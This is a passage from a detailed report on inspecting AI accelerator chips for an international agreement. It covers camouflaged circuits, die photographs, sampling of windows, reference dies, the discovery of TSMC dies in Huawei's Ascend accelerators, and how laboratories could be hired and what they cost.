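
Fan and colleagues designed and modelled the circuits with a 90 nm cell library but did not make a chip. One of the two methods they tested works only on pieces of up to about 200 nodes. They consider a third method suitable for larger arithmetic circuits, but left it out of the experiment because it made encryption circuits more than ten times as big.

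An analyst who identified the covert gates could undo the disguise. If the block's inputs and outputs are accessible, it is easier to run a working chip and check whether the block does what it appears to do.

### What disguise can hide from an inspector

Camouflage mainly makes the netlist harder to recover, and an inspector often needs much less than that. Rambus says its cells use the foundry's standard processes, so the gate pitch, the wire pitches and the materials in a cross-section stay the same. The die size doesn't change either. The HBM stacks are visible in the opened package, and the connections on the processor have to line up with them.

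Large repeated arrays are also hard to conceal because they are visible at magnifications far too low to show individual cells. A designer could break up the pattern by making the copies different, but the chip would then need more area and power. On a die already near the lithography limit, a disguise that made every block 14% larger, as in the worst of Fan and colleagues' results, would leave room for about 12% fewer blocks.

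A state might instead admit that the arrays exist and claim that many are dummies, or that each does less arithmetic than it appears to. Because the arrays repeat, the laboratory can study one copy intensively and then check that the others look the same. At 12 gates per image, a block of 10,000 gates would need only about 800 doping-sensitive images. Copies that look the same could still differ in doping, so the laboratory would also want to measure how fast an intact chip can calculate.

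Disguise matters much more when inspectors are looking for a hidden function or checking a security block. A few covert gates could change what such a block does, and the most reliable measurements cover too little area to search a whole die. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) says that imaging is best for a small set of suspect chips and that electrical screening has higher throughput. Inspectors could compare the leakage current and timing of many intact chips, then examine the outliers under a microscope. This might catch a few altered chips in a batch, but not a change made to all of them.

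There is little evidence about the newest chips. The experiments with disguised or altered circuits used processes from 180 to 28 nm. Karadağ and colleagues counted FinFET papers in their survey but excluded camouflage research, so their count doesn't show how much camouflage research on FinFETs exists.

### Honest designers and false alarms

A designer who uses camouflage only to prevent copying will still look suspicious in some tests. Suppose a die has 100,000 disguised cells, all declared correctly. Comparing the shapes on the die with the declared layout should raise no alarms, because the layout file contains the same disguised shapes. But software that reads a netlist from the images will get most of those cells wrong, and comparing that netlist with the declared one could produce up to 100,000 differences. The software's own mistakes would produce as many on a die with 100 billion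 features, at one error per million features.

The designer could give inspectors a list of the disguised cells and what each one does. The laboratory would then remove these cells from the list of differences and test a random sample of them with voltage contrast or a TEM. If at least 1% of the entries were false, testing 300 cells would have about a 95% chance of finding one, provided the test could tell true entries from false. If only ten of 100,000 entries were false, the chance would be about 3%. Sampling therefore discourages large-scale false declarations but does little to detect a small hidden circuit.

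Sugawara and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether a chip can be both hard to copy and easy to inspect. An agreement could avoid the question by banning camouflage in the blocks that inspectors need to check. Designers might lose little from such a ban in arithmetic arrays, but they would probably resist it in security blocks, which hold the secrets they most want to protect.

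## Choosing the smallest analysis that answers the question

Most inspections need far less than a full netlist. Commercial laboratories already sell their work in stages, and customers buy the stage that answers their question. For example, TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI210 Accelerator Digital Floorplan Analysis* gives an AI accelerator's process, foundry, main dimensions, blocks and gate count. Its images are SEM cross-sections and a bevel, a shallow slope that exposes all the layers as bands. Extracting the whole circuit takes much more work. According to TechInsights' *Industry-Leading Reverse Engineering*, a high-level teardown may take weeks and a full extraction several months.

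*CRESS* gives a rough idea of how the difficulty rises from stage to stage. In it, experts rated how serious an attack on a chip would be, depending on how much reverse engineering the attacker had to do first. On a scale from 0 to 1, an attack that needed only a die photograph averaged 0.90, compared with 0.51 for one stitched layer, 0.34 for a netlist and 0.07 for a complete understanding of the circuit. The scores presumably fell because fewer people could prepare the attacks that needed more reverse engineering.

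The table lists the smallest analysis that normally answers each question. The question of whether a chip is the declared product has two rows, because a crude substitution is much easier to find than a small change.

| Question | Least analysis | What it proves | What it leaves open | What could deceive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of chip is it? | Die photograph | Die area, block layout, number of repeated compute blocks | Process, clock speed, which blocks work | Dummy blocks; a package with several kinds of die |
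| Which process made it? | Cross-section | Pitches, materials, transistor type | Which plant, what date, what circuit | A close copy of the process; a cut through an untypical block |
| Is it a different product from the declared one? | A few windows on one layer, compared with a reference die | Any difference that covers a large part of the die | Small changes; other layers | A false reference die; an undeclared revision |
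| Has someone added or swapped cells? | One whole layer | The position and shape of every cell | The wiring above | Changed doping; cells with a false appearance |
| Does the circuit do something undeclared? | Full extraction | The components and their connections | What unfamiliar blocks are for; software | Extraction errors; disguised cells |

One die is enough for the analyses in the first three rows. The analyst photographs it through the back, mills a few small windows, and cuts a lamella from an untouched area. For the last two rows, the technician has to keep a surface flat over the whole die, and most spoiled samples come from this step.

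### What a die photograph can settle

Nvidia's GP100, the processor in the P100 accelerator, has a typical floor plan. In a photograph of the die, AnandTech's *Hot Chips 2016* (2016) identifies a scheduler in the centre, which hands out work, and HBM interfaces along the top and bottom edges. The chip's 60 compute blocks sit in pairs and fill much of the die. The HBM interfaces are surprisingly small for a 4,096-bit memory connection, so an inspector should look for them at higher magnification.

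The number of compute blocks in a die photograph is only an upper limit on what the chip can do, because the photograph doesn't show which blocks are switched on. Nvidia switched on 56 of the 60 blocks in the P100, which let it sell dies with a few faulty ones.

The dies in an ordinary desktop processor are easy to distinguish from the GP100 by sight. TechPowerUp (2024) describes annotated photographs of an AMD example. The die with the processor cores has a 32-megabyte shared cache, and graphics, video and display circuits take up nearly a third of a separate input-output die.

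Other large chips are harder to tell apart from an AI accelerator. A server processor also repeats one block dozens of times, but its cores have more control logic and cache than an accelerator's compute blocks. A network switch chip has fast serial links around its edges and large buffers in the middle. A gaming graphics processor is the hardest to distinguish because its compute blocks closely resemble an accelerator's. The inspector has to rely on its video and display circuits and its connections to ordinary graphics memory, which an AI accelerator usually lacks.

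HBM is strong evidence of an AI chip, but it is not conclusive. At least one Intel server processor has HBM in its package, and Groq has sold AI chips without HBM because they keep their working data in memory on the die.

Bare dies from a fab have no HBM beside them, but the spacing of their solder bumps is a clue to how they will be packaged. A die meant for an interposer or a stack normally has microbumps, which sit much closer together than the bumps on a die that goes directly onto a package substrate.

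A single die can also give a misleading picture of the product. According to TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis*, the MI300X combines up to eight compute dies with four input-output dies and eight HBM stacks. The compute dies sit on top of the input-output dies and reach the memory through them. An inspector who took one compute die from a fab would see a modest piece of silicon with no memory interface. If the agreement limited die area, the inspector would have to find out how many dies go into one package.

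Photographs of an opened package can supply that number, with some guesswork. In January 2026, AMD showed its next accelerator, the MI400, with the lid off. Chips and Cheese's *CES 2026* (2026) estimated from the pictures that the package has two base dies of about 747 mm² each and two extra dies that probably handle outside connections. A server processor at the same event had eight small dies that might have been capacitors or plain structural silicon. A treaty laboratory could cut into one of those dies to find out.

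### Photographing a chip without destroying it

An inspector may be able to answer some questions without destroying anything. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes a way to photograph chips through the back while they are still soldered to their circuit boards. Huang removed the infrared filter from a digital camera and lit the chips at 1,070 nm, an infrared wavelength that an ordinary camera sensor can still detect.

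Huang could count large blocks, such as memories and input-output circuits, and measure the size of a memory block. He expects the measurement to be off by only a few rows or columns, even on processes below 10 nm. He could not see individual logic gates. One of his images has pixels 1.67 µm wide, while a logic gate on a 28 nm chip is about 0.8 µm tall. On SMIC's N+3 process, seven rows of cells would fit within one such pixel.

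The method requires the back of the die to be exposed, as it is on a package with a stiffening ring once the cooler is removed. An inspector could then photograph many accelerators in a data centre and send only those that look unusual to the laboratory. The method would fail on an MI300X, because the silicon on top hides the silicon beneath, and on any chip with its power wiring on the back.

Huang also shows why an inspector should not rely on the label in place of the photograph. In an earlier survey, he dissolved the plastic from microSD cards that were all labeled as the same Kingston product and found a great variety of parts inside.

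### From area and process to a transistor count

If the photograph leaves doubt, a cross-section of the same die helps by showing the process, which together with the die's area limits the number of transistors. US export rules have estimated transistor counts this way. BIS (2025), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, was worried that front companies were ordering AI chips from foundries under false descriptions, so it wanted criteria that a foundry could check for itself. Contracts can forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and BIS notes that a chip's performance is hard to judge from the file anyway.

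The January 2025 rule therefore started from the process. Foundries had to presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14 nm or newer process was a restricted data-centre chip. One way to overcome the presumption was for a trusted packaging company to attest that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The transistor count was estimated as each die's area times the density of its process, summed over all the dies. For packages without HBM, the limit was to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

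A treaty laboratory could make the same estimate from a sample, without any help from the fab:

- The Kirin 9030 phone processor, as calculated earlier, has at most about 16 billion.
- An 800 mm² accelerator die on the same process would have 90 billion.
- A die on this process reaches 30 billion at 265 mm².

Accelerators have far more transistors than phone chips, but the gap narrows with each new process. At TechInsights' estimate of 313 million transistors per mm² for TSMC's N2, a 96 mm² die reaches 30 billion transistors, and many phone processors are larger than that. An agreement with a fixed transistor threshold would have to raise it regularly or, as the American rule did, treat packages with HBM more strictly.

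The estimate can also reveal a wrong claim. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2025) identifies a die marked GB102-A01 in an accelerator from a Supermicro server and reports that the die has 208 billion transistors. TSMC makes these dies for Nvidia on a process from its 5 nm family, which fits about 138 million transistors per mm². Even a die of 858 mm², the largest that one exposure can print, would have about 118 billion. The 208 billion must therefore be the total for both processor dies in the package, at 104 billion each.

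### Comparison with a reference die

Comparing a sample with a known example of the declared product tests whether the two are the same design. Hardware security researchers call the known example a golden chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) defines it as a chip known to work as specified, with no malicious changes, and describes stripping a suspect chip layer by layer and comparing an image of each layer with the same layer of the golden chip.

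Comparing two dies requires neither design files nor knowledge of what the shapes on them do. The laboratory prepares both dies in the same way, photographs the same places with the same microscope settings, and looks for differences. Disguised cells cause no false alarms. Most of the method's errors, such as a gap between wires that comes out too narrow, appear in both images.

The designer's files would allow a more thorough check. Baker and colleagues suggest running the design software again to see whether the declared description of the circuit produces the declared layout. But they warn that the software may give a slightly different layout each time, and they cite Amazon's figure that a single modern design takes 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. This check would also require the state to hand over its most valuable documents.

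Inspectors cannot assume that a reference die from the inspected state is genuine, because the state could supply the altered version. They could instead buy packages on the open market before the agreement takes effect, or both sides could pick some at random from early production and seal them. Comparing chips with a die obtained either way, like comparing them with a declared layout, would not expose a function that was in the design from the start.

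Honest designers may also correct a fault by changing a few layers of a chip while keeping the same product name. Huang suggests building a database of known dies to catch both fakes and these silent revisions. For a treaty, the state would have to declare each revision and provide a reference for it. Die markings help identify revisions because a suffix such as A01 normally changes when the masks do.

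A reference die can also replace some performance tests. Baker and colleagues say inspectors could roughly check a designer's claimed figures by comparing a new device with known ones. If the compute blocks match those of an accelerator the laboratory has already measured, the laboratory can calculate the new chip's work per clock cycle, or at least its upper limit, from the number of blocks.

### How many windows to examine

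A window is a small patch of one layer that the laboratory exposes and photographs. FIB operators already open such windows on chips made with current processes, so the question is how many windows the analysis needs.

Suppose that the sample differs from the reference over a fraction *f* of its area. A window placed at random misses the difference with probability 1 − *f*. If the laboratory places *k* windows independently, all of them miss with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*, so the chance of finding the difference is

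*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

With *f* = 5% and *k* = 59, (0.95)^59 is about 0.049, so the chance of success is about 95%.

| Share of the die that differs | Windows needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For small shares the number is about 3 divided by *f*.

A fast single-beam SEM can photograph all 59 windows in about 20 minutes, not counting stage movements. Each window is 20 µm on a side, which is 400 million pixels at 1 nm per pixel, and takes 20 seconds to scan. The same microscope would need more than a year to image the whole layer of an 800 mm² die. On N+3, each window would hold up to about 10,000 of the smallest logic cells, which is plenty for comparing two patterns.

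A wholly different product has *f* close to 1 and shows up in the first window. An inspector would still want a few more windows, because two chips from the same process can share memory blocks that look identical. If such blocks fill the same third of both dies, one window has a 67% chance of landing outside them, and with three windows there is a 96% chance that at least one does.

Sampling random windows is a poor way to find a change of a few cells. Ten small cells cover less than 1 µm², so the chance of hitting them depends on the size of the window. A 20 µm window covers one two-millionth of an 800 mm² die, and 59 of them would find the change about once in 34,000 attempts. Reaching 95% would take six million random windows, three times as many as would cover the layer completely, so it would be better to scan the whole layer. Fifty-nine windows of 1 mm² each would still have only a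 7% chance and would take about 34 days of microscope time.

The inspectors should draw the positions at random after the state has handed over the die, because a state that knew the positions beforehand could make its changes elsewhere. If the inspectors expect the difference to be one solid block, an even grid with a random starting point works better than independent draws. A square block covering 5% of the die is 6.3 mm wide, so a grid of about 32 windows spaced 5 mm apart is certain to hit it.

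Opening more windows also leads to more false alarms. If dust or damage makes one window in a hundred falsely look different, there is a 45% chance of at least one false difference among 59 windows. The laboratory can check an apparent difference by opening a window at the same place on a second die from the same wafer.

### The same formula for choosing chips

The formula also applies when *f* is the share of altered chips in a batch and *k* is the number the laboratory destroys. *TPAD* (2015), a paper on protecting chips against hidden malicious circuits, assumes that opening an altered chip always reveals the change. If every chip in the batch has been altered, testing a few is enough. If only 50 chips in 100,000 have been altered, *TPAD* states that the laboratory must destroy 8% of the batch to have a 99% chance of finding one. The exact figure is closer to 9%, or about 8,800 chips.

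Inspectors have to choose how many chips to sample and how many windows to examine on each. Sampling more chips and examining fewer windows on each can reduce the total number of windows. Suppose that one chip in ten is a substitute that differs from the declared design over 5% of its area. For a 95% chance of finding a substitute, the laboratory needs 30 chips if it examines 59 windows on each, or 1,770 windows in total. If it examines ten windows on each, it needs 74 chips but only 740 windows. The better choice depends on whether accelerators or microscope time is harder to get. If the substitutes differed from the design over their whole area, one window on each of 29 chips would be enough.

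### When a few images are enough

The case for partial analysis is strong when a treaty limits production. A state that breaks a quota wants many powerful processors, which need large dies, a dense process and usually a lot of memory bandwidth. Each of these shows in a photograph, an X-ray image or a cross-section. Disguising them would greatly reduce the chip's performance.

Partial analysis also avoids most of the unsolved problems. Laboratories routinely measure gate pitches and recognise floor plans on the newest chips. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that chips from current processes cannot be properly verified, but this applies only to recovering and checking whole circuits.

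The argument for a larger analysis is that a state will adapt to whatever inspectors do. If it knows that they look at a few windows on the lowest metal layer, it can leave that layer alone and cut one wire higher up. Cutting a wire would not help it make extra processors, but it could matter a great deal if the agreement relied on circuitry inside the chip, such as a block that reports how the owner uses it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors evaluate such designs and confirm that a few randomly selected chips implement them. Many tests may be necessary during the design process, according to the paper. Neither a die photograph nor 59 windows could confirm that a chip implements the design.

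Even then, the laboratory may have to extract only one block. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* notes that analysts who know their region of interest can ignore the rest of the chip. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only certain components, such as a known security module, and speeding up the work by stripping a separate copy of the chip to each layer and imaging all the copies at once. The start-up code they want to check may be even easier to read. In one kind of read-only memory, the fab writes the bits into the lowest metal layer, and Torrance and James show an image of that layer with the bits visible. A laboratory could read such a memory from one block on one layer.

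Torrance and James also describe a complete extraction of a small chip, which had 12,000 logic gates and a memory holding encryption keys. They recorded its signals while it was running, then stripped and photographed it, and traced the entire circuit twice to compare the results. To read the protected memory, they altered one connection on a second chip with a focused ion beam. A simulation of the recovered circuit gave the same outputs as the real one. They noticed a 56-bit register and, by watching keys load into it, recognised the encryption method as DES, an old American standard.

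The analysts learned what the circuit did through full extraction, which a comparison of images would not have shown them. But the chip was tiny, they already knew that it contained encryption, and they had a working system to test it against. An accelerator has billions of gates, and a hidden function could be anywhere among them.

Huang proposes a cheaper defence against hidden functions added after the design is finished. The designer includes a self-test whose answer depends on the state of the normal circuitry, so a chip with altered logic can pass only if it contains extra circuits to fake the answer. The designer makes the test demanding enough that these extra circuits would be visible in an infrared photograph. Huang estimates that a few extra bits of state in the test would be enough on a 28 nm chip, and that smaller processes would need more. This is a quick calculation, and he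 has not demonstrated the scheme.

Full extraction is therefore necessary only if the inspectors suspect an undeclared function in a declared product, don't know which block to examine, and have no trusted layout or reference die. Errors in the netlist also do the most harm in this situation, because the inspectors have nothing to check it against. An agreement that depends on ruling out such functions would do better to give inspectors access to the design before the fab makes the masks.

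## Commercial laboratories and what they have found

Companies that take chips apart for paying customers did most of the published analysis of today's processors, including the Kirin 9030 and Intel's Panther Lake. TechInsights, the best known, also set the closest precedent for a treaty inspection in 2024, when it bought a Chinese AI accelerator and found a die made by TSMC, even though American export rules barred TSMC from supplying the chip's designer.

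### What the industry sells

TechInsights, headquartered in Ottawa, analyses a chip's process, circuits, package and performance. It sells some results to subscribers and others to the customer who commissioned them. The company says that chip designers, foundries, car suppliers, electronics makers, patent lawyers and investors use this kind of work.

Patent owners buy evidence of use from commercial laboratories, which match each part of a patent claim to something in the accused chip. If the claim describes a contact that sits directly above the working part of a transistor, the laboratory cuts a cross-section and photographs the contact. If the claim covers a circuit, the laboratory extracts that circuit and draws its schematic. The work has to withstand scrutiny from the other side's lawyers, and it would face similarly hostile scrutiny in a treaty dispute. In a patent case, both sides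 can usually buy another copy of the product and repeat the analysis. An inspectorate may not be able to do this with a die it takes from a fab, so it should keep several more from the same wafer under seal.

TechInsights also measures the speed, power use and heat of accelerator cards and servers, so one contractor could test an intact specimen and destructively analyze another.

The company does not list governments among its typical users, but they follow its findings closely. They often fund research into new methods directly, as American intelligence agencies did with the RAVEN programme.

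In June 2026 SemiAnalysis announced the laboratory that had taken apart the Kirin 9030. The company spent 18 months building it in Hillsboro, Oregon, and says the laboratory has already earned money from work on data-centre chips, including an optical module for a large TSMC customer. Ahmad and Wagner say that TechInsights' private-equity owners are selling the company and have let it underinvest in equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (2026) names Oakley Capital and CVC Growth among the owners but reports that nobody has officially confirmed a sale. The complaint about equipment comes from a competitor, and the CHIPSCANNER purchase that TechInsights announced is evidence against it.

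Some useful work comes from outside both companies. SemiAnalysis had not opened a Kirin 9020, so it compared the Kirin 9030 with a photograph of the 9020's die taken by someone known online as Kurnal, who has also photographed Huawei's accelerators.

### The TSMC die in the Ascend 910B

Huawei sells its Ascend accelerators in China as an alternative to Nvidia's. TSMC made the original Ascend 910 from 2019 until September 2020, when American sanctions stopped it from supplying Huawei. Observers assumed that SMIC made the next version, the 910B.

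*Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, from Tom's Hardware, reported that Kurnal's photographs showed the 910B had fewer cores than the 910 and differed from it significantly. The photographs could not establish who made the 910B die, and the article called SMIC only its alleged manufacturer.

TechInsights had a better basis for comparison because it had already examined Huawei chips made by both TSMC and SMIC. Its *Featured Report Analysis* describes a July 2024 floor-plan analysis of the original 910, which covered the TSMC process, the wiring stack, the memory cells and the manufacturing cost. TechInsights had also traced an earlier Huawei phone chip to SMIC. By October it had bought a newer card, the Atlas 300T A2, and ground down the processor, according to heise online's *Surprise*. The analysts concluded that TSMC had made the die.

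The finding became public before TechInsights published it. Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported it on 22 October, citing people familiar with the teardown. According to *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip* (Bicheno, 2024), TechInsights had alerted TSMC, which told the American authorities.

TSMC replied that it had shipped nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020. Huawei said that it had made no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect and had never launched a 910B. Yet Baidu ordered more than 1,000 of them in 2023, according to a Taiwanese research firm that Bloomberg cites. A state could similarly deny that an undeclared accelerator existed. Inspectors would then need a record of where and how they bought the sample, or the state could call it a fake.

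heise online considered three explanations:

- Huawei had used dies that it stockpiled before the sanctions.
- TSMC was still supplying Huawei, directly or through another company.
- SMIC had copied TSMC's process more exactly than anyone expected.

Analysts can test the third explanation by measuring more of the die, because the SMIC processes described earlier differ from TSMC's in several dimensions. A stockpile is harder to rule out. The TSMC chip in Huawei's Qingyun laptop showed that the company had built one, and analysts cannot date a die from its cross-section if the process has not changed.

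TSMC's order records were more useful on this point. Taipei Times (2025) reports that TSMC halted shipments to a client around this time, after finding that chips it had made for that client had ended up with Huawei. TweakTown's *Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip has secret TSMC chip inside* identifies the client as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, citing Reuters' sources who said Sophgo had ordered chips matching the one in the 910B.

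heise online had argued that nobody could order such a chip without TSMC realising what it was making, unless the 910B was an extensive new design. TSMC apparently did make the chips without realising it. In its annual report, TSMC says that it notified the American and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024. The company also complained there that its role in the supply chain limits what it knows about the final products, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025).

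ICT Business' *TSMC Struggles to Limit Access to Chips* reports that the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips of 7 nm and below to Chinese companies. A rule requiring foundries to presume that an advanced chip was restricted followed in January 2025. Reuters later reported that TSMC could face a $1 billion fine, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Confirms It Notified US About Shipping Chip To Banned Company*. Notebookcheck describes this possible fine as if it had already been imposed.

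### Several samples of the 910C

Huawei's next accelerator, the 910C, combines two 910B dies in one package, according to a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* summarised the report but disagreed with it, saying that the 910C had one compute die, made by SMIC, and that TSMC was not involved.

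TechInsights (2025) announced on 25 August 2025 that it had completed its first analyses of a 910C and released them to some subscribers. On 3 October, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported the main findings. Multiple samples contained parts from the three companies, and TSMC had made the dies. The Tom's Hardware article had named a different foundry.

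A forum copy of the Bloomberg article, *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, adds that the memory was HBM2E, an older generation, and that the Samsung and SK Hynix parts came from different samples. An inspector who opened only one accelerator would have found only one supplier. If Huawei used the two suppliers equally and at random, two samples would have a 50% chance of containing memory from only one of them, and five samples about a 6% chance.

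The finding also does not rule out 910Cs with SMIC dies. Even if 63% of all 910Cs had SMIC dies, a laboratory that opened three would find TSMC dies in all of them about one time in twenty. This assumes that the laboratory chose them at random, which a private buyer of restricted Chinese hardware can rarely do.

According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the 910C contained the same die that TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a more recent one. A laboratory could check that the design was the same, but outsiders have to rely on TSMC's records for the date the die was made.

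### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The public account of the Ascend case combines laboratory findings with company records, interviews and press reports.

| Question | Reported answer | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the compute dies? | TSMC | Laboratory analysis; TSMC later accepted it |
| What memory did the 910C use? | HBM2E from Samsung and SK Hynix | Laboratory analysis |
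| When did TSMC make the dies? | 2023–2024 | Press reports |
| Who ordered them? | Probably Sophgo | Reuters' sources |
| How many did Huawei get? | More than 2 million, or nearly 3 million | Government officials; press reports |
| When did Huawei get the memory? | Possibly before December 2024 | CSIS, from the timing of export rules |

The number of dies is the most important figure for a production limit and among the least certain. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million dies. Two million would be enough for one million 910Cs, or about 750,000 if a quarter fail during packaging, as industry sources told CSIS. Notebookcheck reports that Huawei obtained dies for nearly three million Ascend chips. A laboratory could open a hundred of these chips without learning which figure is closer.

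The memory has a similar problem. CSIS thinks Huawei had time to stockpile it legally, because news of a planned American ban leaked in August 2024 and the ban did not take effect until December. If a treaty banned exports from a certain date, finding a Samsung stack in an accelerator would not establish a violation unless inspectors also knew when the buyer received it.

TSMC had reason to search its records honestly, since it faced penalties and its government supported the American controls, but a fab that had knowingly exceeded a quota would want to conceal the order. A treaty body could match dies to orders itself if it held the layout of every product the fab had declared. A die bought on the open market that matched a declared product would lead inspectors to a customer, and one that matched nothing would suggest secret production.

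### China's listing of TechInsights

On 9 October 2025, six days after Bloomberg's report on the 910C, China's commerce ministry added TechInsights and its branches to its unreliable entity list. The ministry listed 14 organisations that day, most of them American defence companies. Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025) reports that the ministry banned them from trading with China or making new investments there, and forbade people and organisations in China to do business with them, "particularly the transmission of data and provision of sensitive information".

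The ministry accused the group of military cooperation with Taiwan, malicious remarks about China and helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese companies. It did not say which accusation applied to TechInsights. In *中国が米国の防衛関連企業やカナダの調査会社(日本子会社含む)等14社を信頼できないエンティティリストに追加* (2025), the Japanese trade-control centre CISTEC notes that earlier listings relied mainly on the trade and investment bans, and thinks the ministry added the ban on sending data with TechInsights in mind. Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) also connects the listing to the firm's work on Huawei.

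TechInsights still obtained Chinese chips, and two months later it identified the process used to make the Kirin 9030. But that chip came from a phone on general sale. Huawei sells accelerators mostly to data centres, so a laboratory may find them much harder to buy once their owners fear punishment.

For treaty work, the ban on sending data would be the larger obstacle. A Chinese fab that gave TechInsights a die and its production records would break the ministry's order. Global Trade Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of trade measures, still showed no revocation date for the order in May 2026. Reuters' *China rolls back, suspends retaliatory measures against some US entities* (2025) reports that China lifted or suspended measures against some American entities it had listed in March and April 2025. It could presumably exempt a treaty contractor in the same way, if it were willing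 to let that contractor examine its chips.

### Hiring a commercial laboratory

TSMC's acceptance of the Ascend finding is good evidence of TechInsights' skill, because TSMC knew its own product and would have gained from showing the analysts were wrong. But the finding concerns only identifying a foundry, which is among the easier questions. Commercial laboratories do not appear to publish their error rates. Before signing a contract, an inspectorate could send them unlabelled dies from known fabs, including pairs from very similar processes, and count the errors.

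Both sides would also need to check the reference data. TechInsights identifies many chips by comparing them with ones it has already analysed, and it keeps most of that library private. An inspected state could reasonably reject a match with measurements it had never seen. The treaty body could avoid this dispute by collecting its own reference dies and giving the same ones to every laboratory.

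Such companies would have to change how they work to ensure confidentiality. TechInsights is certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, but the 910B result still reached Bloomberg before publication. It is unclear from public reports whether the leak came from TechInsights, a customer, or one of the governments or companies that knew about the finding.

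TechInsights' decision to alert TSMC was sensible for a commercial firm and quickly led to the suspected intermediary, but an inspector who suspected the fab itself would not want the laboratory to warn it. The usual practice of releasing results to subscribers would also be unsuitable. Subscribers received the first 910C analyses 39 days before the press reported the main findings. A treaty contract would have to give the inspectorate sole control of the images and results and bar the laboratory from using them in other work.

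Such a restriction would be hard to enforce, because the staff would remember what they had seen. Chip designers and foundries pay TechInsights to learn about their competitors, and a treaty sample might reveal a rival's unreleased process. TechInsights would also risk losing business if it reported a violation by a large customer. SemiAnalysis says it has no outside investors, but it focuses on data-centre chips for its major clients. An agreement on AI chips would probably regulate some of those clients.

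If TechInsights' owners sell it, the buyer might bring a new conflict of interest, such as chip investments or ties to a government that the inspected state distrusts. The inspectorate could reserve the right to end the contract and recover its samples after any sale.

China would probably object even to a contractor with good safeguards. TechInsights is Canadian and SemiAnalysis has its laboratory in the United States, whose government used the Ascend findings against Huawei. The United States would have similar doubts about a Chinese company that examined Nvidia's newest dies.

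### Government and treaty laboratories

Government laboratories don't have chip companies as customers, and their staff are used to keeping secrets. The American armed forces, Sandia and the Dutch and Swedish forensic institutes have all published or patented work on delayering. But these laboratories answer to governments that could be parties to the agreement, and some of the best American work relied on commercial partners.

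*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the two states inspected each other 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used an international organisation's inspectors 47% of the time, about ten times the bilateral rate. By this precedent, an agreement between the United States and China alone would probably rely on each country's own laboratories. If the laboratories disagreed about a die, neither country would have much reason to accept the other's result.

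Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new international organisation for a multilateral AI treaty, partly because states find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated. They expect recruitment to be difficult. Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 or more. Electron microscopists probably earn far less than AI engineers, so a treaty laboratory might compete more easily for its staff. But the OPCW limits employment to seven years and so loses experienced staff. A similar limit would badly hurt a chip laboratory, because much of the skill of delayering comes from practice.

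The treaty body could use more than one kind of laboratory, as the IAEA and the OPCW do. Each has its own laboratory and also sends samples to approved laboratories in member states. A chip inspectorate could divide dies from one wafer among its own laboratory, one chosen by the inspected state and one chosen by another party, none of which would know where the dies came from. If each laboratory misidentified the foundry one time in twenty, and their errors were independent, at least two of the three would be wrong in less than 1% of cases. Their errors would be less independent if all three used the same faulty reference, so the treaty body would have to check its reference dies with particular care.

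Splitting the work among several laboratories works well for questions about the manufacturing process, since each laboratory needs only a small piece of silicon and the pitches it measures are often public. But the treaty body would have good reason to analyze a security block in its own laboratory, even if its staff were slower than a commercial team, because every additional laboratory that extracts the circuit learns how to attack it.

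## Cost, turnaround and laboratory capacity

Repeating an analysis in three laboratories triples its cost, and the companies that take chips apart rarely publish prices. TechInsights gives only the rough durations mentioned earlier. More detailed figures appear in *招股说明书（申报稿）*, the 2022 draft share prospectus of Cellixsoft (芯愿景), a Beijing competitor of TechInsights. Cellixsoft had to tell investors how many jobs it did, what it charged and what its microscopes cost.

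### What one laboratory charged

Cellixsoft sells two main kinds of chip analysis. In a process analysis, it opens the package, strips or cuts the die, and delivers images and measurements. In a circuit analysis, it also extracts the circuit and works out how it is organised. The dollar figures below use the average 2021 exchange rate of about 6.45 yuan to the dollar.

| Work done in 2021 | Jobs | Average price |
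|---|---|---|
| Process analysis, all customers | 3,535 | 15,000 yuan ($2,300) |
| Process analysis for Apex, a chip designer in Zhuhai | 54 | 324 yuan ($50) |
| Process analysis for "IC design customer F" | 2 | 4.8 million yuan ($750,000) |
| Circuit analysis, all customers | 733 | 180,700 yuan ($28,000) |
| Circuit analysis for Apex | 7 | 1.4 million yuan ($210,000) |

The most expensive process analyses cost nearly 15,000 times as much as the cheapest. For $50, Apex probably got little more than an opened package and a photograph of the die. The most expensive analyses were for Customer F, whose chips used relatively advanced processes and were difficult to analyse. At that price, the work probably included photographing many layers.

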